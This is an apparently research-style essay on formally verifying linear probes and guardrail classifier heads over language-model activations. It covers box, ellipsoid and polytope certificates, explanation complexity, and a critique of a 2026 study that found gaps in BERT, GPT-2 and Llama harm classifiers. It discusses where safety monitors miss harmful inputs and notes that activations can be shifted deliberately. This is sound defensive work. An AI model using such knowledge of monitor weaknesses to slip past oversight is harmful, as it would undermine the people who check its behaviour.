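Let the centre be (4, 1) again, with a variance of 1 for x₁, a variance of 0.25 for x₂ and no correlation. Then wᵀΣw = 9 × 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 13, and its square root is about 3.61. For r = 1, the ellipse extends 1 from its centre in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, and the lowest score in it is about 6 − 3.61 = 2.39. The probe flags every point of the ellipse if r is below 6/3.61, or about 1.66.

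We can use the same quantities to calculate how often the probe raises a flag if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with this centre and these variances. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the score is Gaussian, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 13. The probability that it is positive is Φ(6/√13) ≈ Φ(1.66) ≈ 0.95, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a mixture of several Gaussians, Kezins and colleagues compute this probability for each component and take the weighted average.

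Both results use the number 1.66, but they support different claims. The ellipse with r = 1.66 contains about 75% of the Gaussian distribution. The flagged side of the boundary contains 95%, because it includes the ellipse and most of the distribution outside it.

For the same probe and data, a proof about all points is far more demanding than a statement about most points, and this gap becomes extreme with thousands of coordinates. If we draw activations from a Gaussian with 8,192 dimensions, almost all of them have an r close to √8192, or about 90, so an ellipsoid with r = 1.66 contains practically none of the distribution. If the score still has a mean of 6 and a variance of 13, the probe flags 95% of the draws. But to prove that it flags every point of an ellipsoid containing most of the distribution, we would need a mean score about 90 standard deviations above the threshold.

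The 95% figure depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real activations may not satisfy. Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean and covariance, and it holds for every distribution that has them. It guarantees that the probe flags a fraction of at least 36/(36 + 13), or about 73%.

### Regions defined by inequalities

Suppose we also know that x₁ always exceeds x₂ by at least 1.5. Adding this constraint to the failing box removes the corner (3, 2). The remaining region is still a polytope, a region bounded by flat surfaces, though it is no longer a box. Linear programming can find the lowest score over any polytope. Here the minimum is 0.5, at (3.5, 2), so the probe flags the whole region.

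We don't have to trust the solver to believe this result. Along with the minimum, it can return a multiplier for each inequality that defines the region. Here the multipliers are 3 for x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5 and 1 for −x₂ ≥ −2, and 0 for all others. If we multiply and add, we get

3(x₁ − x₂) − x₂ ≥ 3 × 1.5 − 2, that is, 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 2.5

Subtracting 2 from both sides shows that the score is at least 0.5. This sum is the certificate, and its multipliers solve the dual problem. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such multipliers exist for every nonempty polytope on which the score has a minimum, and that the bound they give equals that minimum. In exact arithmetic, every true statement of this kind therefore has a certificate with one number per inequality. If the statement is false, the solver returns a counterexample.

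Farkas' lemma gives the same certificate as a contradiction. We assume that some point in the region has a score of at most 0, add up the inequalities with the same multipliers, and get 0.5 ≤ 0. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes how some tools use this lemma to extract a simpler reason from a proof. In our example, the reason would be the single inequality 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 2.5, which holds throughout the region and guarantees that the probe flags every point in it.

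We can also define a polytope by its corners. The convex hull of N stored activations is the set of all their weighted averages. A linear probe's score for a weighted average of activations is the same weighted average of their scores, so the lowest score in the hull must belong to one of the stored activations. If the probe flags all N, this proves that it flags every point in the hull. For a nonlinear probe, the same N tests would prove nothing about the other points.

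### Directions the probe ignores

Moving from (4, 1) in the direction v = (4, 3) doesn't change the score, because w·v = 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. The same is true for every starting point and every distance, so one dot product proves a property that holds across all of activation space.

This is useful when we know a direction that should be irrelevant. Suppose activations shift by roughly the same vector v when a text is in French instead of English. A probe for harmful requests should satisfy w·v = 0. In practice, w·v is rarely exactly zero, but its size measures how much the change of language affects the score. For v = (1, 1), w·v is −1, so each step of (1, 1) lowers the score by 1. The point (4, 1) reaches the boundary after six steps, at (10, 7). If changing the language shifts activations by at most two steps, it can't change the probe's classification of (4, 1).

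We can make the probe provably insensitive to v by removing the part of w that points along v. For v = (1, 1), this changes the weights from (3, −4) to (3.5, −3.5). The new probe may be less accurate, since v can carry information needed for classification. We can also check whether w·v is at least 0. If it is, moving along v can never lower the score, which we might want if v is a direction that makes a request more explicit.

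The proof doesn't show whether v captures the difference between French and English. Insensitivity to a direction also isn't always desirable. A probe's score doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to w, and a probe with 8,192 weights has 8,191 independent directions of this kind. An activation a million units from all the training data can therefore have the same score as (4, 1).

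### Do two probes agree?

A developer who retrains a probe may want to know whether the new version classifies any activation differently. Two probes agree on all of activation space only if they have the same boundary and flag the same side of it, so it is more useful to check whether they agree on some region R.

To check whether the first probe ever flags a point in R that the second doesn't, we maximise the first probe's score over the part of R where the second probe's score is at or below its threshold. If the maximum is at or below the first probe's threshold, no such point exists. We then swap the probes and repeat the calculation. When R is a polytope, each problem is a linear program, because the constraint on the other probe's score adds only one linear inequality.

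Let the second probe have the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 and a threshold of 0. Over the box [3, 5] × [0, 2], the first linear program returns the point (3.5, 2). The first probe's score there is 0.5 and the second's is 0, so only the first probe flags it. We don't need a linear program for the other direction, because the first score minus the second is x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is never negative on this box. The first probe therefore flags every point that the second flags. On the smaller box [3, 5] × [0, 1.5], both probes flag every point, so they agree.

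The two weight vectors, (3, −4) and (2, −3), have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so they point in almost the same direction. The probes can still disagree, as they do at the point (3.5, 2). Two probes with the same weights but different thresholds, such as the two calibrations of the deception probe that Cooney and colleagues compared, disagree exactly on the activations whose scores lie between the thresholds.

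### Which coordinates settle the verdict?

Another kind of proof identifies coordinates whose values are enough to guarantee a verdict. Take the activation (4, 1) in the box [3, 5] × [0, 2] again. If we fix x₁ at 4 and let x₂ vary, the score is at least 12 − 8 − 2 = 2. If we fix x₂ at 1 and let x₁ vary, the score is at least 9 − 4 − 2 = 3. Either coordinate alone guarantees the flag, so there is more than one explanation for why the probe flagged this activation.

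A set of coordinates that guarantees the verdict in this way is a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. People usually want a small one. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find the smallest for any linear classifier. We first calculate how far the score can fall when each coordinate is free to vary. For x₁ the loss is 3 × (4 − 3) = 3, and for x₂ it is 4 × (2 − 1) = 4. Together they could lower the score by 7, from 6 to −1, so the coordinates we fix must prevent more than 1 of that 7. We then fix coordinates in order of loss, largest first, until we reach this target. Here, fixing x₂ is enough because it prevents a loss of 4.

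Choosing the coordinates with the largest losses until they reach the target gives a smallest explanation. Every coordinate adds exactly 1 to the explanation's size, so swapping a chosen coordinate for one with a larger loss never makes the choice worse. If coordinates added different amounts, this would be a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The slowest step is sorting the losses, which takes about d log d operations for d coordinates.

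For neural networks, the standard method frees one coordinate at a time and uses a solver to check whether the verdict still holds. According to Kolárik and colleagues, this takes one solver call per coordinate. The coordinates that stay fixed form a minimal set, meaning that none can be removed, but it may not be the smallest possible set. For example, suppose three coordinates have losses of 5, 3 and 3, and the fixed coordinates must prevent more than 4 in total loss. Fixing the first coordinate is enough. The second and third together also form a minimal set, because neither is enough alone, and the method ends up with this larger set if it frees the first coordinate first.

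A single prediction can have thousands of minimal explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed them for 94,174 predictions by naive Bayes classifiers, which become linear after taking logarithms. Even though they stopped at a million explanations per prediction, the average was about 29,000. The listing took at most 12 seconds per prediction. If a tool presents only one of these explanations, the choice of which one is fairly arbitrary.

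The researchers therefore also counted how often each feature appeared across all explanations of a prediction. On two datasets, they compared the most frequent features with those selected by Anchor and SHAP, two popular explanation tools that offer no such guarantees. The overlap was usually large, but for more than 2,000 predictions Anchor's explanation contained none of the most frequent features. Frequency is only a rough measure of a feature's importance, so this doesn't prove that Anchor was wrong.

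An explanation can specify a range for a real-valued coordinate instead of a single value. Lowering x₂ raises the score, so x₂ ≤ 1 guarantees the flag just as x₂ = 1 does, and so does the wider range x₂ < 1.75. Kolárik and colleagues call any formula that guarantees the verdict a "space explanation". The most general one for our probe is the probe's own rule, 3x₁ − 4x₂ > 2. Explanations that use only a few coordinates may be easier to read, but they always cover fewer cases.

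Such explanations also depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes so that one points along w, the coordinate on that axis alone determines every classification. An explanation may therefore be long only because w isn't aligned with the original axes, which often have no clear meaning individually.

### Questions that are hard even for linear probes

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, by Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), compares linear classifiers with multilayer ReLU networks on four questions. All inputs are 0 or 1, and the networks can be shallow.

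| Question | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k coordinates flip the verdict? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of coordinates guarantee the verdict? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k coordinates that guarantees it? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other coordinates produce a flag? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

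For a linear classifier, sorting solves both questions that involve k. For a network, finding a small sufficient set is probably harder than an NP-complete problem, because a solver must find a set and then show that no values of the remaining coordinates change the classification. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with this two-step structure.

We can easily find the worst input for a linear classifier, but that doesn't tell us how many bad inputs there are, and counting them can be hard. A linear classifier can encode a knapsack problem in its weights, with each input coordinate determining whether one item is included. Counting the inputs on one side of the boundary then means counting all the selections that fit into the knapsack. This is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem.

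For real-valued activations, the corresponding question is what share of a region's volume the probe flags. In the box [3, 5] × [0, 2], the probe flags everything except a triangle at the corner (3, 2), which makes up 1/96 of the area. No known method can efficiently calculate such a share exactly in thousands of dimensions. The Gaussian case is an exception because the calculation requires only the mean and variance of the score.

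Approximate answers are much easier to get. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can estimate the count for a linear classifier to within any chosen percentage, and that no efficient algorithm can do this for multilayer networks under standard assumptions. Random sampling also works if a fixed margin of error is enough. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses a bound under which about 38,000 samples estimate the share to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, regardless of the number of coordinates. However, sampling can miss very rare failures.

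Allowing a small probability of error can make explanations much shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 1,000 inputs, each 0 or 1, where the first weight is 1,000, all the others are 1, and the weighted sum must reach 1,250. When every input is 1, a guaranteed explanation needs the first input and 250 others. But if we fix only the first input and choose the rest by coin flips, the classification stays the same with probability at least 0.999999.

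Finding the smallest explanation for an exact probability is hard because it requires counting. If we accept a probability close to the one we asked for, an efficient algorithm works for linear models. It ranks the coordinates by how much they support the verdict, then adds them one by one until sampling shows that the probability is high enough. The guarantee assumes that the remaining inputs are independent coin flips. Coordinates of real activations are often correlated, so it doesn't carry over directly.

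Fixing an extra coordinate can make the verdict less certain. In another of their examples, the weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the weighted total must reach 5, and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). If we fix only the first coordinate, the verdict holds with probability 1/2. If we also fix the second, the probability falls to 3/8, because the second coordinate is 0 here and a 1 would have raised the total.

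Although fixing more coordinates can lower the probability for a single input, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it never lowers the average over all inputs. With a fixed, finite dataset, this makes it possible to find a minimal set of coordinates in polynomial time for any classifier, even a neural network. For a single input, the same problem remains NP-hard for neural networks.

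In the strictest version, the set of coordinates must determine the verdict for every possible input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that even checking such a set is computationally hard for a linear classifier with 0/1 inputs. The problem is easy with real-valued activations, but the set is usually disappointingly large. Any coordinate with a nonzero weight can change the verdict on an activation close enough to the boundary. If the boundary crosses the box, the set must therefore contain every coordinate that can vary and has a nonzero weight, and in most trained probes all the weights are nonzero.

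### Formulas and costs

In this table, d is the number of coordinates, and "loss" is how far the score can fall when a coordinate is free to vary. Any counterexample is a vector in activation space, and there may be no text that produces it.

| Property | Formula or method | Cost | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict holds within distance r | r is below the gap between score and threshold, divided by the dual norm of w | About d steps | Some activation within distance r gets the other verdict |
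| The probe flags a whole box | Score at the centre, minus the sum of each half-width times the size of its weight, exceeds t | About d steps, or d² if rotated | The worst corner is a counterexample |
| The probe flags a whole ellipsoid | score(c) − r√(wᵀΣw) exceeds t | About d² steps | The lowest-scoring point is a counterexample |
| The probe flags at least a share p of a Gaussian | Φ((mean score − t)/√(wᵀΣw)) is at least p | About d² steps | The probe misses too much of the modelled distribution, but no single point is to blame |
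| The probe flags a whole polytope | The minimum from linear programming exceeds t | Polynomial time | The solver returns a counterexample |
| Movement along v never matters | w·v = 0 | About d steps | Each step of v changes the score by w·v, which may or may not be enough to change a verdict |
| Two probes agree on a polytope | Two linear programs | Polynomial time | The solver returns an activation on which they disagree |
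| At most k coordinates guarantee the verdict over a box | Fix the k coordinates with the largest losses and check the minimum | About d log d steps | Every guaranteed explanation needs more than k coordinates |
| The probe flags at least a share p of a box | Count or measure the flagged part | #P-complete for 0/1 inputs; sampling gives an estimate | The probe misses too much of the box; sampling can overlook rare failures |

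## Which activations should the proof cover, and what did the first test on language models find?

For some networks, engineers can write the region down directly. The inputs of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are physical quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft, so "the other aircraft is far away" becomes a range for one coordinate. The coordinates of an activation usually have no such meaning, and nobody knows which ranges of 4,096 numbers correspond to a harmful request. A proof about harmful requests therefore requires collecting examples, computing their activations and drawing a region around them.

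### From examples to regions

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually draw a small ball or cube around each example. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works badly for text. Every point near an image is another valid image, but sentences are discrete. A ball small enough to verify is unlikely to contain any new sentence, so a proof about it adds little to a test of the one sentence at its centre.

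The test used R-U-A-Robot, a dataset of 6,800 sentences labeled by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and a small network classifies the result. Ideally, the proof would cover the convex hull of a class's examples, which has a better chance of containing unseen sentences. Computing a precise hull in hundreds of dimensions is infeasible, so the test used boxes that run from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. Verifiers failed to prove that the network classifies every point in these boxes correctly, and the boxes can also contain sentences from the other class.

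*ANTONIO*'s remedies include rotating a box to fit the data, shrinking it to exclude the other class, and splitting the examples into clusters with a box for each. It can also draw a box around a single sentence and its altered versions, such as "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a robt?", and it can retrain the classifier on the worst points it finds inside the boxes.

With a linear probe, checking the examples is enough to cover the whole hull, without computing it. But in high dimensions the hull contains almost no new activations, as a calculation below shows.

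Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem the verifiability-generalisability trade-off in *NLP Verification*. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier finds a proof, and generalisability measures how well the regions capture unseen sentences with the intended meaning. Smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer such sentences. Boxes around reworded sentences did better than balls on both measures, partly because their size was closer to the best compromise and partly because their shape fitted the data better. Retraining the classifier on attacks inside these boxes raised verifiability further without reducing generalisability.

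A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When the language model Vicuna rephrased a message asking whether the other party was human, one of its versions was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If that sentence's embedding lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

### The first test on language models

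In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues applied these ideas to classifiers built from whole language models. They trained one each from BERT and GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019, and one from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They trained all three on AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset for guardrail classifiers. For BERT and GPT-2 they updated every weight. For Llama they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small additional matrices. Each classifier has a linear classification head that takes as input the last layer's activation at one token, the first for BERT and the last for the other two.

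They evaluated the classifiers on 200 records, half of them harmful, from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hateful and harmless text. They used the same records to choose two thresholds for the sigmoid output. The "optimal" threshold maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest output for any harmful record, so the classifier catches all of them. The counts in this table follow from their reported accuracy and recall (the share of harmful records caught).

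| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful records caught, out of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmless records flagged, out of 100 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmful records caught, out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless records flagged, out of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |

For the proofs, they computed the activations of 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records and built regions in three ways. The simplest was a single box around all 10,000, rotated so that its sides followed the principal axes, the directions in which the activations vary most, next most, and so on. The second method grouped the activations with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters without a preset number of them, and then drew a rotated box around each cluster. The third fitted a mixture of Gaussians. Training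 the classifiers and running all the proofs took about four hours of GPU time.

Every box configuration returned SAT at both thresholds, meaning that the box contained activations the classifier fails to flag. For the Gaussian mixtures, coverage is the share of the modelled distribution that the classifier flags. At the optimal threshold, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the pessimistic threshold, it was 98% for GPT-2, 100% for BERT and still 80% for Llama, whose two thresholds are the same.

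Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that defeat a system, can't replace verification. The box results support the first conclusion better than the second.

### Why every box had a counterexample

The single-box proof was certain to fail. The box is built to contain all 10,000 activations, and each classifier had already given at least one of them a probability of being harmful below both thresholds, which is a counterexample. The lowest probability was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama.

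Kezins and colleagues report these minimum values as evidence that the holes are real and not side effects of the box shape, and they are right. But an ordinary test, running the classifier on the 10,000 records, would have found the same holes. The proof added only the worst corner of the box, and no known text produces it.

It is also unclear how serious the misses are. In one of the two published examples, the user's message is a list of sexist stereotypes and the reply is an unrelated remark about news articles. The classifiers learned what counts as harmful from AEGIS 2.0, while the regions come from ToxiGen, so some misses may reflect differences in how the two datasets label text.

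The result for the clustered boxes was less predictable. HDBSCAN leaves outlying points without a cluster, so the lowest-scoring records may not have been in any box. The paper gives one result per configuration, not the number of boxes that failed. That number matters because one failure among ten boxes would still leave nine regions with a valid certificate.

A large box would probably have failed even if the classifier had caught all 10,000 records. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the most extreme of 10,000 values along any one axis is typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, and the lowest score is also about 3.85 standard deviations below the mean score. The worst corner of the box combines the most harmful extreme on every axis, so contributions that partly cancel in an ordinary record all lower the score. If 768 axes contribute equally to the variation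 in the score, this corner lies 3.85 × √768, or about 107, standard deviations below the mean score, far lower than any real record. The distance is smaller if a few axes account for most of the variation, which is possible here because the networks were trained to separate the two classes.

Another problem with GPT-2's box is that it contains many harmless records. To test how well the regions fit, Kezins and colleagues rebuilt them from 9,900 harmful records, then checked them against 100 other harmful records and 100 harmless ones. They define a region's precision as the share of harmless activations it excludes. GPT-2's single box had a precision of 56%, so it contained 44 of the 100 harmless records. (Under the usual definition, precision would be about 65%.) The classifier flags only 25 harmless records at the optimal threshold. If both tests used the same 100 harmless records, as seems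 likely, at least 19 of those in the box were correctly left unflagged. These 19 are counterexamples to the specification, which requires the classifier to flag every record in the box, even the harmless ones.

### Why boxes miss new harmful text

The same check measured how many of the 100 new harmful records fell inside each region. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of them, but Llama's contained 23%. Kezins and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model representing harm across "a vast and highly dispersed manifold". A simpler explanation is that Llama's activations have more coordinates.

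Consider a single axis, and add one new record to the 9,900 that define the box. Each of the 9,901 records is equally likely to have the highest value, and equally likely to have the lowest. The new record therefore falls outside the box's range with a probability of 2/9,901, or about 0.02%. To be inside the box, it has to be within range on every axis. If we treat the *d* axes as independent, the probability of this is

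(1 − 2/9,901)^*d*

This gives 86% for 768 axes and 44% for 4,096, the number of coordinates in a Llama-3.1-8B activation. The paper doesn't specify which size of GPT-2 it used, but the smallest has 768 coordinates and about 124 million parameters. That size matches entfane's *gpt2_constitutional_classifier_with_value_head*, a model on Hugging Face under the same user name as the paper's code. Its weights file is 498 MB, consistent with 124 million parameters at four bytes each.

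The prediction for GPT-2 is within sampling error of the measured 83%. For Llama, the calculation predicts a large drop, to 44%, but the measured figure is 23%, and that gap is too big to be due to chance.

Dependence between the axes doesn't easily explain the rest. At a rate of 2/9,901 per axis, a new record is out of range on an average of 0.83 of Llama's 4,096 axes. At that rate, 77% of new records could fall outside the box only if almost all of those records were out of range on exactly one axis. But a text that is unusual in one respect is often unusual in several, which would concentrate the violations in fewer records and raise coverage above 44%. The true rate per axis must therefore be higher than 2/9,901.

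The rotation is a likely cause. The calculation assumes that the axes were fixed in advance, but they were computed from the same 9,900 activations that define the box. The last principal axes are the directions in which these activations vary least, and new activations will usually vary more along them. This effect is stronger when there are fewer examples per axis, and Llama has about 2.4 while GPT-2 has about 13. If activations varied equally in all directions, the examples' spread along the last axis would be 72% of the true spread for GPT-2 and only 36% for Llama, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. Real activations don't vary equally, so these numbers only indicate that Llama's box is probably much too narrow along some axes.

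Dispersion alone can't explain the low coverage, because the box scales with the data. If every activation were twice as far from the centre, the box would be twice as wide and would contain the same records. The results for Gaussian mixtures also suggest that a region can enclose Llama's harmful activations despite their spread. Kezins and colleagues defined the region for these mixtures as all points above the 5th percentile of the modelled density. With a simplified Gaussian model that ignores correlations, this region contained up to 97% of the new harmful records for Llama, about what one would expect if the model fits. A box excludes a record if even one coordinate is out of range, whereas a Gaussian region adds up the record's deviations over all axes, so one extreme coordinate matters little.

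One could test which explanation is right by building Llama's box along only its first 768 principal axes. If coverage rose to around 86%, the cause would be the number of axes. If it stayed near 23%, the cause would have to be something about how Llama represents harmful text.

Splitting the examples into clusters didn't solve the problem. For GPT-2, splitting raised precision from 56% to about 65% but lowered coverage from 83% to about 61%. For Llama, coverage rose only to 28%, while precision fell from 89% to about 64%. For BERT, precision stayed near 100%, but coverage was always lower than with a single box.

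Smaller clusters make the counting problem worse, because fewer examples define each box. With 3,000 examples and 768 axes, the formula gives only 60% coverage. If a cluster has fewer examples than axes, its box has zero width in some directions, and a new activation will almost certainly fall outside it. The minimum cluster sizes in the final proofs were 500 for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama, all smaller than the number of axes.

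### How tight should a region be?

We can roughly quantify the trade-off between tight and wide regions for a linear probe. Suppose again that harmful activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 768 dimensions and that we have 10,000 examples. We can prove that the probe flags a whole region only if the mean score is far enough above the threshold. The last column gives the required margin in standard deviations of the score.

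| Region | Share of new activations inside | Margin needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the examples | Almost none | About 4 |
| Ellipsoid sized to hold 95% | 95% | About 29 |
| Box along the principal axes | 86% | Up to about 107 |

In 768 dimensions, 10,000 examples are too few to surround a typical new activation, which explains the first row. If we rescale the axes so that every direction has a standard deviation of 1, a new activation lies about √768, or 28, from the centre. In that direction, even the furthest of the 10,000 examples reaches only about 4. A flat surface placed between 4 and 28 therefore separates the new activation from all the examples, so it lies outside their hull.

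A classifier that catches 98% of a Gaussian has a margin of only about 2, so no proof could cover either of the wide regions. The ellipsoid is still the better of the two, because it contains more new activations and can need a much smaller margin. Kezins and colleagues didn't try to prove that a classifier flags an entire ellipsoid.

Reducing the number of dimensions makes the required margin much smaller. If a probe reads only 10 principal components of the activation, an ellipsoid that holds 95% of new activations requires a margin of about 4.3 instead of 29. A box would contain 99.8% of them and require a margin of at most 12. *ANTONIO* uses the same kind of compression to tighten the verifier's bounds and to speed up training and verification. But the discarded components may contain information the probe needs, since the directions in which activations vary most aren't always those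 that separate harmful from harmless text.

A developer could also cheat by taking any region and removing every point that the probe doesn't flag. The proof would then always succeed, so a certificate is informative only if the developer chooses the region without looking at the probe's weights.

### What the Gaussian certificates add

Proving a probability is a more realistic target than proving something about every point, but the probability depends on how well the Gaussians fit. The reported coverage doesn't match the detection rates on the evaluation records very well. At the optimal threshold, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, whose probe caught 85 of 100 harmful records. It was 55% for BERT, whose probe caught 86, and 80% for Llama, whose probe caught all 100.

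BERT's result comes from a single Gaussian, so we can use it to estimate the mean and spread of the actual scores. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted in the usual way, reproduces the mean and variance of the 10,000 actual scores. Coverage of 55% at one threshold and 100% (after rounding) at the other therefore implies that BERT's mean score for these harmful records is at most about 0.1 above the optimal threshold, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.75.

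Two explanations could reconcile this with the 86 detections. Most scores could be slightly above the threshold and a minority far below it, in which case the scores aren't Gaussian and the 55% is wrong. Or the 100 harmful evaluation records could be easier to detect than the 10,000.

We could settle this by counting how many of the 10,000 scores exceed the threshold. By a standard inequality, the count would also predict the detection rate on new records from the same source to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This holds whatever the distribution of scores, so the simple count is more reliable for this purpose than the Gaussian certificate.

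The small spread of BERT's scores is enough to explain its rise in coverage from 55% to 100%, which Kezins and colleagues interpret as a sign that its safety guarantees are unusually volatile. Lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 moves it by about 1.8 on the score scale, which is more than two standard deviations. However, at the lower threshold BERT flags 59 of the 100 harmless records, and GPT-2, whose coverage rises to 98%, flags 83. Any classifier can reach 100% coverage by flagging everything, so coverage means little without the false positive rate.

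For Llama, the mixture leaves out correlations between coordinates. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 10,000 activations. Leaving out the correlations can make the computed coverage too high or too low. Suppose a probe adds two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and its mean score is 2 above the threshold. Without correlations, the score has a variance of 2, and the coverage is 92%. If the true correlation is 0.9, the variance is 3.8 and the coverage is 85%. If it is −0.9, the variance is 0.2 and the coverage is nearly 100%.

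Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may underestimate the spread of harmful activations. It isn't necessary for a single Gaussian, because we can estimate the variance of the score directly from the 10,000 scores without computing the matrix.

The evaluation records can't show which of Llama's figures is closer to the truth. Catching 100 out of 100 suggests a true detection rate of at least 97% on similar records. But the 100 records may not be typical of the 10,000, at least one of which received a probability of 0.003. The thresholds are also uncertain with so few records. The pessimistic one is the minimum of 100 values, and it no longer caught every harmful record when the sample grew to 10,000.

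### From classification heads to probes

These results are for classification heads, and they don't carry over directly to probes because the activations differ, even though the formulas are the same. Training a head together with its network moves the activations so that harmful and harmless texts fall on different sides of the boundary. A probe, as Kramár and colleagues describe the technique, uses the existing activations of a frozen model. A probe on a middle layer could therefore have smaller margins than these heads, although nobody has compared the two on the same data and model.

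If the host model is frozen, its activations don't change when a developer retrains the probe, so the developer can verify every new version over the same region. Retraining a head together with its network changes the activations, so the developer has to rebuild the region.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to verify a linear probe on a frozen language model. The closest studies either measure reliability or learn regions for other purposes. For instance, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measures how stable probes are when the numerical details of running the host model vary, without proving that they are stable.

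*BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a safe region from a language model's hidden states and steers responses towards it. The paper explicitly rules out a worst-case guarantee, partly because safety data are finite while the range of possible generations and hidden states is extremely large. A learned boundary therefore can't certify every case. The same limitation applies to the regions that Kezins and colleagues built.

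*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) offers another way to build a region from examples. Its method, Safety Polytope, takes a pre-trained model's features at the end of each labelled sentence and learns a set of flat surfaces that enclose the safe ones. The training rule, described in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), pushes each unsafe example past at least one surface by a fixed margin and keeps safe examples inside all of them by the same margin. The region is therefore fitted to both safe and unsafe examples, unlike a box around harmful examples.

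Nobody seems to have used such a polytope to verify a separate probe, but linear programming could do it if the features are a linear function of the activation. We might want to prove that the probe never flags an activation in the safe region. A polytope with fewer surfaces than coordinates is unbounded, though, because an activation can move forever in some directions without crossing any surface. Unless the probe ignores all of those directions, its score can grow without limit inside the region, and the proof fails. Upper and lower limits on each coordinate would fix this, but they would also have to come from examples, and in thousands of dimensions they would exclude many new activations, as Llama's box did.

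## Does a proof about activations hold for real text and real hardware?

A certificate for a linear probe covers every point in a region of activation space and assumes exact arithmetic. The deployed probe only receives activations that the host model computes from real text, on hardware that rounds. A correct proof can therefore fail to describe how the deployed probe behaves.

### Reachable activations

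An activation is reachable if some text produces it in the host model. Nearly all vectors are unreachable. A computer that stores 8,192 coordinates in 16 bits each can represent about 10^39,457 different activations, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

The earlier probe, with the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 2 and a threshold of 0, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the host model turns four harmful texts into (3, 0), (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 4.5). A developer knows only the first three and draws the box [3, 5] × [0, 2] around them. The solver reports SAT and returns the corner (3, 2), where the score is −1. If no text produces an activation at or near (3, 2), the probe will never make this mistake in practice.

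The developer then adds the constraint that x₁ exceeds x₂ by at least 1.5, which all three known activations satisfy. With this constraint, the solver proves that the probe flags the whole region. But the probe still misses the fourth text, whose activation (6, 4.5) has a score of −2. The proof doesn't cover this activation because it lies outside the region.

Points in the region that no text can produce make a proof harder to find, because the probe has to classify them correctly too, but they can't invalidate it. A proof is more likely to mislead when real texts fall outside its region, as 77 of 100 new harmful records did with Llama's box in the guardrail experiment. People can also shift activations deliberately, so a region drawn around ordinary text may not cover the texts that are most important to catch.

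A developer can check whether a new text's activation lies in the certified region, which for a box takes two comparisons per coordinate. But the host model must compute the activation first, and the probe can then score it directly. A certificate is mainly useful for predicting the probe's verdict on texts that nobody has run yet, and we don't know in advance whether the activations of those texts will lie in the region.

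### From a counterexample back to a prompt

Kezins and colleagues could not provide the text behind a counterexample, though it would help to see it. They argue that recovering the text is "fundamentally impossible" because a single vector compresses everything that came before it so heavily.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models map different texts to different sequences of activations. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two texts with the same activations, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from its activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof requires some conditions, all of which GPT-2 meets.

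A better explanation is that no text produces most of the counterexamples. The theorem guarantees that different texts have different activations, but not that every vector comes from a text. The worst corner of a box combines extreme coordinates from many different records, so there is no reason to expect any one text to produce it.

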